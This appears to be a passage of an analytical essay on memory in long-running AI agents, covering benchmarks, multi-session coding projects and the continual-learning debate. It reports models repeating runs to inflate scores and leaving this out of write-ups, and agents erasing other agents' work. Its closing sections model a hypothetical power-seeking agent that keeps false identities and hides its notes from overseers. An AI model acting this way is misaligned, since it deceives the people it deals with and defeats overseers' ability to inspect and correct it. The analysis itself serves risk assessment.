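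A program of a game is a kind of memory. It stores a rule exactly, and the model can run it thousands of times without reasoning through the rule again. The model can also check the program against recorded grids, because a program with a false rule will eventually predict a grid that differs from the recorded one. The Pokémon agents lacked such a check, and Gemini's false belief about the tea survived because nothing in the notes could show it was wrong. It is hard to say how much of Schema's gain comes from storing the rules and how much from checking them. Sergey Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, acknowledges the same difficulty with an earlier agent, which combined a program of the game with simplification and exact checks.

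The best-known comparison for Claude Opus 5 comes from NVIDIA (2026), which reports that its AVO system raised the model "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". AVO has persistent memory, coding tools and a supervisor that watches the agent's progress and can step in when it stalls. However, the two scores come from different sets of games. The baseline is ARC Prize's official score for Opus 5 (30.2%), while AVO's 100% is for the public games.

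Berman's result is a better baseline for AVO. With only the coding environment and the log, Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games for a total of $540, so everything AVO adds, including the supervisor, can raise the score by at most about four points. Berman's result isn't a test of memory alone either, because the model wrote 269 programs without being asked, including working simulators for nine of the games.

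Giving an agent memory does not guarantee a good score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists public-set results, most of them self-reported, for many agent designs. OpenClaw, an agent with memory and code tools, scored 5.2% in ARC Prize's own run. An agent that recorded confirmed knowledge in a memory file scored 43.9%, and one that searched its game logs with code scored 50.2%. These entries used different models, so their scores can't be used to rank the designs.

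Searching a full log has since become a serious alternative to writing notes. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who built the log-searching agent, won first place for a paper on letting a model search its complete history with code. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research in which an external log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialized harness, and scored similarly.

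*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that success in these games depends mainly on how well a model perceives the grid. Perception may well explain some of Sol's remaining failures, but it can't easily explain the jump from 13.3% to 38.3%, because OpenAI's settings changed what the model remembered, not how it perceived the grid.

GPT-6 Astra needed much less help than Sol. It reached 99.9% with its reasoning preserved, even though ARC Prize does not give models code tools by default. Astra described each game as a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state, which is similar to what Schema made earlier models do in code.

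All of these harnesses help a model remember within one game. Berman's agent discarded its programs after each game and started the next from scratch. One entry on the community leaderboard does carry learning from game to game by keeping changes to the model's weights. Its self-reported score is 63.1%.

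## Software projects that outlast one context window

A software project has to keep the code from earlier sessions, whereas Berman's agent could discard its programs after each game. Code from the first day must still work with code from the tenth. In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released tools for carrying work from one session to the next. During 2026, agents used similar methods to write or translate programs of 100,000 to about a million lines.

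### Clearing old text and keeping notes

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced two of these tools alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Context editing removes old tool results, such as a file the agent read hours earlier, when the history approaches the token limit. The memory tool lets the model read, write, rename and delete files in a directory that remains after the session ends. The developer's software stores these files, so the developer can inspect all of them, which users of ChatGPT's memory can't do.

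The model also has to read its notes, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did in the vending simulation. According to *Memory tool* in Anthropic's current documentation, turning the tool on adds an instruction for the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context could vanish at any moment.

On Anthropic's internal set of search tasks, context editing alone improved performance by 29%, and combining it with the memory tool improved performance by 39%. Anthropic didn't publish the scores behind these percentages. If they are relative gains, adding the memory tool improved performance by only about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08), so most of the improvement came from deleting text from the context. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise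 have run out of context.

Deleting old context suits search tasks because an agent can run a search again, but the agent can't look up a deleted decision that it never wrote down elsewhere.

### A handover between two sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares the problem to engineers working in shifts who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website, the agent often tried to build everything at once. It ran out of context halfway through a feature and had to guess in the next session what had happened. Later in a project, the agent would start a session, see that much of the site worked, and declare the job finished. Both problems occurred even with compaction.

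Anthropic's remedy begins with a session dedicated to preparing the project. The model writes a progress file, a script that starts the website, and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. It also sets up git, a program that stores each set of changes (a commit) with a message describing it. The feature list uses JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it, according to a 2026 talk summarized by AI Engineer, a conference organizer.

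Suppose a coding agent has just built the page that displays a conversation. Before its session ends, it tests the page, marks the feature as passing, commits the code, and notes in the progress file that the "New Chat" button comes next.

The next session begins with an empty window. walkinglabs' *Coding Agent Startup Flow*, a third-party template that uses the same kinds of files, gives the order of work:

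1. Confirm that this is the right directory.
2. Read the progress file and the feature list.
3. Look at the last five commits.
4. Start the program and run a basic test.
5. If the test fails, repair the program before adding anything.
6. Choose the most important unfinished feature and work only on that.

The agent now builds the button. The feature list also includes the steps for testing it: click the button, check that a new conversation opens with a welcome screen, and check that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The agent should mark the feature as passing only after these checks succeed.

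The basic test in step 4 is probably the most useful part of this routine because it doesn't rely on the previous session's progress file or commit messages, which can be wrong.

### Continuing through compaction

OpenAI instead trained the model itself to keep working after compaction. On November 19, 2025, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* introduced OpenAI's first model trained this way. Codex compacts the history each time a session nears the context limit, until the task is done. OpenAI doesn't explain the training method, but presumably it rewards summaries that let the later work succeed, which an ordinary instruction to summarize can't do.

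OpenAI reported that the model had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, but The Decoder noted that the company gave no details of those tasks. The new model also beat its predecessor on three coding benchmarks, for example by 79.9% to 66.3% on SWE-Lancer. OpenAI ran the new model at a higher reasoning effort than its predecessor, so those scores can't show how much the compaction training helped.

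Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. The company calls this "context anxiety". It could persist after compaction because the same agent carried on from a shortened history. Starting a new agent with a handover file solved the problem but took more time and tokens.

Opus 4.5 largely lost this habit, so Anthropic stopped restarting it and let one session run for the whole project, using compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also dropped the rule that the agent should build one feature at a time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date. A harness that was essential in November 2025 may only slow down a later model.

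### The same task with more data

These companies mostly tested their own tools on their own tasks. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) provides an outside comparison. In one task, the agent must find final exam dates on a university's course website and in emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The instruction stays the same, but a program can add courses, announcements and emails until the material the agent must read reaches a chosen length.

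The benchmark has 15 tasks, each in five versions per length, and an agent either completes a run or fails it. The table shows the percentage of runs completed at five of the seven lengths.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
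| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Claude's 200,000-token window could not hold all the information in the last column. Gemini's window of about a million tokens could hold it easily, but Gemini's score had already dropped by two thirds at 128,000 tokens.

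Some agents clearly failed to carry information forward. One read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Other agents stopped looking too soon. One that was searching a shop's catalogue fetched the first 100 products, found no match and finished, although the shop had more than 200. Gemini's average run at the 128,000-token setting was 101,000 tokens long, so it usually can't have read everything.

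LOCA-bench scores still overstate the effect of context length, because the instruction stays the same but a longer exam list gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. An agent that handles each exam correctly 99% of the time will complete a list of 20 without a mistake 82% of the time, and a list of 100 only 37% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues then tried six ways of managing context at the 128,000-token setting.

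| Added to the basic harness | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clear old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clear old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Tell the model how much room is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Memory files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

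The last method did best overall. The model writes a short program that fetches every page of the catalogue and returns only the products that match, instead of requesting the pages one at a time itself. The loop doesn't stop early, and the rest of the catalogue never enters the context window. The method also shortened the runs for all three models.

With 75 runs per setting, smaller differences mean little. For example, memory files raised GPT-5.2's score by 5.3 points, which is four more successful runs. The comparison is also unfair to clearing and compaction, which started only after 200,000 tokens for Gemini and GPT-5.2. Without any added method, these models' runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens respectively, so many runs probably never triggered clearing or compaction.

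Adding features to an agent's harness can also make the agent perform worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% in the basic harness and 49.3% when it used Anthropic's version of calling tools from code, but only 26.7% in Anthropic's full agent harness. In the full harness, it launched helper agents without the tools they needed, used up context on their useless reports, and in some cases ended up inventing details of quizzes and assignments.

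### Many short steps or a few long outputs

An agent's history can grow through hundreds of short exchanges or through a few enormous tool results. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using a program to generate records of a game in which a player tries to guess a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the game reveals which of the guessed Pokémon's attributes match the hidden one's, and a search tool lists candidates. The models answered questions about the finished records and did not play the game themselves.

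In the concise format, the tool returned only the candidates that met all the conditions, so filling the record took hundreds of turns. In the verbose format, it returned a full list for every condition, and the record had fewer but much longer entries. Fang and colleagues also measured how many tokens a model must go through to gather the evidence for one answer. The table shows GPT-4.1's results with records of 128,000 tokens.

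| Format | Where the answer lies | Tokens to go through | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | The game's replies | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | The game's replies | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | The tool's output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | The tool's output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as the evidence takes up more text, although the total length is the same in every row. Long tool outputs did little harm when the model could skip them, but a lot when it had to find and compare details inside them. These are only four averages, and the question types also differ, so the amount of evidence may not fully explain the drop. The pattern is consistent with LOCA-bench's finding that agents do better when a program reads the long output for them.

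On the shorter records, GPT-4.1 identified the hidden Pokémon in roughly 30% to 40% of cases, but almost never when the Pokémon's names and attributes were replaced with meaningless codes. It had apparently relied on prior knowledge of Pokémon to fill gaps in its tracking of the clues.

Fang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B with ordinary search and with three specialized memory systems, but at most lengths the plain model with the whole record did better than all of them. They say a likely reason is that every clue matters in this game, so a memory system that drops one in a summary, or fails to retrieve it, can make the puzzle unsolvable.

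### A C compiler from nearly 2,000 sessions

In large software projects, too, all the details matter, but agents can keep them in the code itself. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested how far this goes in February 2026. His article *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 writing a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. Over two weeks, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

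The agents produced 140 million tokens in nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 70,000 per session. No session could hold more than a small part of the project. Each began in a fresh working environment with no context, and the agent had to work out the state of the project from the shared git repository and the progress files that Carlini had instructed the agents to maintain. No agent acted as manager, and each claimed a task by creating a text file named after it, then deleted the file when the work was done.

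Claude agents wrote the compiler, and Carlini spent most of his effort showing them how far the project had got, since they had no memory of it. He found good test collections, wrote more tests when Claude made a new kind of mistake, and kept the test output short. Thousands of lines would have filled the context window, so the test program printed a few and saved the rest to a file the agents could search.

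The method broke down when the agents reached Linux, because building it was one huge task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler to build the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had built. Different agents could then look for different bugs.

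Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but the problem never fully went away, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits. The compiler still needs GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off.

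### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and grew tired of the resulting crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust in May. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

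Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results up in a guide called PORTING.md. Other agents then worked out when each piece of data should be freed from memory, and saved the answers in a table. Every later session could consult both files, so thousands of separate translations followed the same decisions. Sumner read both files and tried the process on three of the 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest.

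Within about two minutes, agents sharing one copy of the code were running git commands that hid, restored or erased uncommitted work, including other agents' work. Sumner had Claude add a ban on those commands to the standing instructions, and the work resumed. As a rule, when an agent made a mistake, Sumner changed the process rather than fixing the code by hand. Corrections in the instructions reached every later session instead of being lost when one session ended.

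At the peak, 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, with two other agents reviewing every line. None of the first draft worked. Further rounds of agents fixed the compiler errors, got the main commands running, and worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. Because those tests are in TypeScript, they could be used to check the Rust version in the same way as the original.

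Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on June 17, and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison found supporting evidence in a copy of Claude Code, which contained a Bun version number newer than any public release. The code passed the tests but was less safe than Rust allows. Users counted 13,365 blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust permits operations that its compiler can't check. Sumner had accepted this in advance, preferring to translate closely first and clean up the code gradually.

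### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub replaced the software behind its Copilot coding agent with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

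That was possible because a software bridge let the old JavaScript program call the new Rust parts. The repository held a complete product at every stage, part old and part new, so an agent starting a session could run it and check whether the latest piece worked. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code that someone must later remove.

Alongside automated tests, people reviewed the changes in 128 batches averaging more than 6,000 lines each, far too many to check as closely as an ordinary change. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions the headlines, which credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. That sum leaves out the reviewers' time.

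### Why code suits agents that forget

In all three projects, an agent could check the state of the work without relying on an earlier agent's memory. The code shows what exists, the version history shows what changed, and tests show whether the code works. By contrast, Claude's false notes in Pokémon could mislead it for days because nothing contradicted them. If a progress file wrongly lists a feature as working, a good test of that feature will fail the next time someone runs it.

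The projects also had an unusually clear goal. Bun's agents could read the Zig version of any function, GitHub's had the old program, and the compiler's had GCC and years of other people's tests. In any session, an agent could look up what a piece of code should do or run the original to find out, whereas an agent building something new has no such reference.

In Anthropic's experiments with new applications, Opus 4.5 working alone turned a one-sentence request for a game-making program into a reasonable-looking editor, but the games made with it did not respond to the controls. A harness that used one agent to write a specification and another to click through the program looking for faults produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The checking agent needed several rounds of adjustment because it would find real problems and then justify approving the work anyway. Matters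 of taste are even harder to check, since no test can settle whether a design is good.

### What the repository leaves out

Code records the outcome of a decision, but often not the reason for it or the alternatives that failed. Carlini's agents often kept a list of failed approaches when they were stuck on a bug. Without one, a later session may retry an obvious idea that has already failed. Carlini also had to assign one agent to merge duplicate code, because models often reimplement functions the project already has.

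A bug in the Bun translation shows how not knowing the reason for a line of code could lead an agent to do damage. The new code passed a block of memory to a library, but Rust freed the block before the library had finished using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the error. The fix used a command called "leak" to stop Rust from freeing the block at all. That line will look like a mistake to an agent that later searches the code for memory leaks. The commit message explains why the line is there, but the agent will see the explanation only if it checks the line's history before deleting it.

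## What a long project to gain power would ask of memory

A coding agent that has forgotten everything can run the tests to see what works. An AI system trying to gather money, computing power, access or allies could check much less of its project this way, because part of the project would exist only in other people's expectations. If the system told an investor on Monday that its product was finished, then asked the same investor on Thursday for money to finish it, no failed test would reveal the contradiction before the investor stopped replying.

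In a hypothetical case, an agent tries to gain control of a large amount of computing power within three weeks. It earns money from freelance work, rents servers, and finds people who will sign contracts for it.

| What it must remember | Example | What happens if it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal | The money is for renting servers | It goes on earning and never rents any |
| Commitments | A client expects a report on Friday | The client doesn't pay |
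| What it told each person | One contractor thinks the employer is a start-up, another a university | The two compare notes |
| Failed attempts | A hosting company rejected its application | It applies again and attracts attention |
| What its copies are doing | Another copy is already bargaining with this supplier | The two bid against each other |

The agent could write all of this down in little space. A thousand 50-token notes come to 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of a million-token window. Some of the record would exist without any effort, because an email account keeps what the agent told each person.

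Skill is harder to store. Someone who has bargained with 40 suppliers usually bargains better than they did at the start, but can explain only part of the improvement. A model can save the explainable part in a note ("this supplier drops the price at the third request") or a procedure, like the rule in Anthropic's shop that Claudius must check prices before quoting them. The rest has to come from the model's weights. How much this limit matters depends on how well the model bargained to begin with. Copies of a model all start with the same skill, but what one copy learns during the project reaches the others only as text.

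### 186 handovers in three weeks

Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens per second. A model that writes at that speed for three weeks without a break fills about 187 context windows of one million tokens each, with 186 handovers between them. Suppose that at each handover the model writes a summary and the harness deletes everything else. If a detail gets into each new summary with probability p, independently of the other handovers, it survives all of them with probability p^186.

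| Chance of surviving one handover | Chance of surviving 186 | Chance that 20 such details all survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.15 | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

At 0.99, half of the details are gone after about eight days. These numbers are rough. A real agent would spend much of its time waiting for replies, so it would fill fewer context windows, though long web pages and documents would fill them faster. Handovers also aren't independent. A model will probably repeat the main goal in every summary but may leave a minor promise to a contractor out of the first one.

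The bigger problem with the calculation is that it treats each summary as the only source for the next, which isn't true if the agent keeps a file that every later session can read. If the agent writes a detail down with probability w, and any later session finds it with probability r, that session has the detail with probability w × r. The number of earlier handovers doesn't matter, because a session that misses the note leaves it in place for the next one. If w and r are both 0.99, the chance is about 0.98 in every session from the second to the last.

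Loss compounds again if the sessions keep rewriting the file. A 1% chance of deleting the note at each handover brings its probability of survival back to 0.15. Opus 4.6 deleted a useful Pokémon note while tidying up. An agent can prevent this by only adding to the file, or by keeping old versions as programmers do, although false notes would then last as long as true ones.

A file is also less reliable for a detail that the agent needs all the time. The agent needs to remember a delivery date only once, shortly before the date, but it needs to remember a false identity every time it deals with someone who believes in it. An agent that told everyone the truth would not need to record which story it had told to whom. If the agent needs the false identity in all 187 sessions and finds the note with probability 0.99 each time, the chance that it never misses the note is again only 0.15. The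 harness can help by loading the note automatically, but the model still has to act on it, which the early Pokémon agents often failed to do.

### The case that agents must learn on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that better notes are not enough. He argued that the lack of continual learning is a huge bottleneck. He had spent probably more than a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for the podcast's production work. He concluded that large companies struggle to use AI because it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of these models, not simply because the companies are too set in their ways.

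Patel also doubted that longer windows would help. Computing attention over a billion tokens isn't economically plausible without a new design, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a summary of a July interview. Three weeks of output at the speed above is about 187 million tokens. With full attention, processing that many tokens at once takes about 35,000 times as many comparisons as processing a million. Newer designs avoid some of this computation, but windows have stayed at about a million tokens.

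Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
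| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| All ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

The storage items test, for example, whether a system can recall an address from earlier in the day or format a balance sheet to a standard the user discussed that week. GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but it scored no higher on these items.

The other two memory scores matter less for the agent in the example. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and lost its points on sounds, images and combinations of the two. On retrieval, which covers knowledge already in the weights, it lost most of its points for making things up.

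Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, since a system that retains nothing between sessions loses only ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies geometric means, which multiply scores so that strength in one area can't make up for a zero in another. GPT-5's working memory score then drops from a plain average of 43.8% to 1.9%, because it scores zero for sound. That is too harsh for this purpose, since an agent that does business by email doesn't need to remember voices.

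Reynolds also says that current systems use huge context windows and outside search to "fake persistence". That is a fair description of the model, but a client can't tell whether a supplier remembered a deadline or looked it up. A saved conversation would be enough to answer the question about the address. A file helps less with another storage item, which requires a system to apply a user's corrections consistently over time without a reminder.

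### The case that good records are enough

*do we need models to be continuous learners?*, a post on a personal blog, sets Patel's argument against a reply by Nathan Lambert. Lambert argues that an AI system might improve at a job without learning as people do, just as a Boeing 747 flies without copying a bird. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that once a user has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved, whereas a company has to train someone new when an employee leaves.

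The best evidence for this view is what models with fixed weights have already done. Carlini's agents wrote a compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with no memory. The length of input that models can use has grown quickly since 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found that models can also complete longer tasks than before.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

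1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

The first five values below come from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays The Information's report on METR's November 20 update.

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
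|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 (high effort) | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Even people close to the measurements have underestimated this growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

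The individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide partly because the model could already do most of the tasks. At the start of 2026, METR (2026) had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer ones. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

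Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why a one-week horizon does not mean a week alone

The horizon measures difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a 40-hour task takes eight hours, which fills about three windows at 103 tokens per second and so requires two handovers rather than 186.

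METR's tasks also require little knowledge of earlier events. They are self-contained and well specified, so that a new hire can attempt them and a program can score the result. But METR says a typical long task involves debugging a system where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. The tasks therefore test memory of failed attempts, but not of promises made two weeks ago to someone outside the project.

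A model also fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon. If β is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon reaches 80% reliability on 10-hour tasks and 99% on tasks of about 24 minutes. That value of β is only an illustration, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks.

Ordinary office work seems to be harder for models than METR's tasks. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and puts the METR-based estimates at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. The METR-based estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the ratio is only rough, but the gap is too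 large to ignore when predicting a messy project from METR's chart.

### The case that judgement fails first

Better memory won't help an agent that makes bad decisions with the information it has. Epoch AI tested for this by asking models to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

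On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but the figure falls to 15% after correcting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

When both models struggled, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores, so forgetting doesn't explain what went wrong. Fable 5 mentioned the extra runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. In a project with many handovers, the next session would start from such a write-up and inherit a false memory of the work because of the earlier session's poor judgement.

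Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorized details of the SDPO paper during training but still failed to match it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. This is stronger evidence than the first test provided, because the models already had much of the answer.

Kirgis and colleagues, whose work the post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also discusses, reached a similar result in July 2026 with a different method. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, but six days is long enough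 for memory to matter, and the agents kept the engineering going throughout.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Epoch also tried models on its regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme in October. None of the six models in the follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

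Agents do far better when a benchmark can score their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce known faults in a model, such as deception. The agents could test each idea in about half an hour on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

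How far judgement would limit a project to gain power depends on what the project involves. A bank balance is as easy to read as a benchmark score, but it may take weeks to show whether a business plan was good, and an agent can't try a plan on the same investor 50 times. An agent trying to win allies would get even less feedback. But an agent could earn money without doing anything as original as inventing a training method, a test most people would fail. The 15 online businesses that Andon Labs' agents ran all lost money, but they had only 77 hours.

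Patel could answer that people learn judgement on the job, so models would lack it because they lack continual learning. Progress between releases suggests that this is at least partly wrong. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. They improved through new training by the developer, without learning from their own work after release.

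### Continual learning at the end of 2026

In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that a company would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that it would count as progress. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. A year later, the memory features that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their main products still work by saving text and reloading it. Some research systems do learn by changing their weights, such as the ARC-AGI-3 entry that carries those changes from game to game.

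New knowledge otherwise reaches the weights when a developer trains a new model. The SDPO paper dates from January 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, from September, seems to have memorized parts of it. That eight-month gap is much too long for a three-week project, and the developer chooses the training data.

An agent with a copy of its own weights and enough chips could in principle train itself on its records. It would then have to judge whether the new version was better. Sol and Fable 5 presented useless methods as improvements, so that judgment could easily be wrong.

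Continual learning would matter most if many copies of a model could share what each one learns. In the July interview, Patel gives the example of a model that works as an accountant, a coder and a researcher at the same time and accumulates what it learns in every role. Patel thinks this would amount to superintelligence, but expects progress on continual learning to be gradual and so doesn't expect the first company with a partial solution to get far ahead of the rest.

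### Records that other people can read

Human organizations also depend on records. A bank can collect a loan long after the employee who approved it has retired, because the contract and the accounts remain. An agent with a short memory might therefore still carry out a long project. The comparison is limited, because a new employee learns the bank's habits from colleagues over months, while each new session of an agent has only its weights and the files.

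An agent that depends on written records is also easier to catch. Overseers who control the storage can read its notes, search them for a false identity or an undeclared server, and correct or delete them. Reading a model's text has already exposed misconduct on a smaller scale. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Owen and Bye learned from transcripts what information Sol and Fable 5 had about their extra runs.

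An agent could try to avoid this by keeping its notes on a server it rents itself, or by wording them so that they look harmless. But the next session remembers nothing, so it needs instructions for finding and understanding the notes, and an overseer may be able to read those too. Copies of a model might not need such instructions if their shared weights led them all to think of the same hiding place or code.

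Learning stored in a model's weights would be much harder to inspect than a memory file. An overseer can open the file and read what the agent told the investor on Monday, but there is no comparable way to find this in the billions of numbers that make up the weights.
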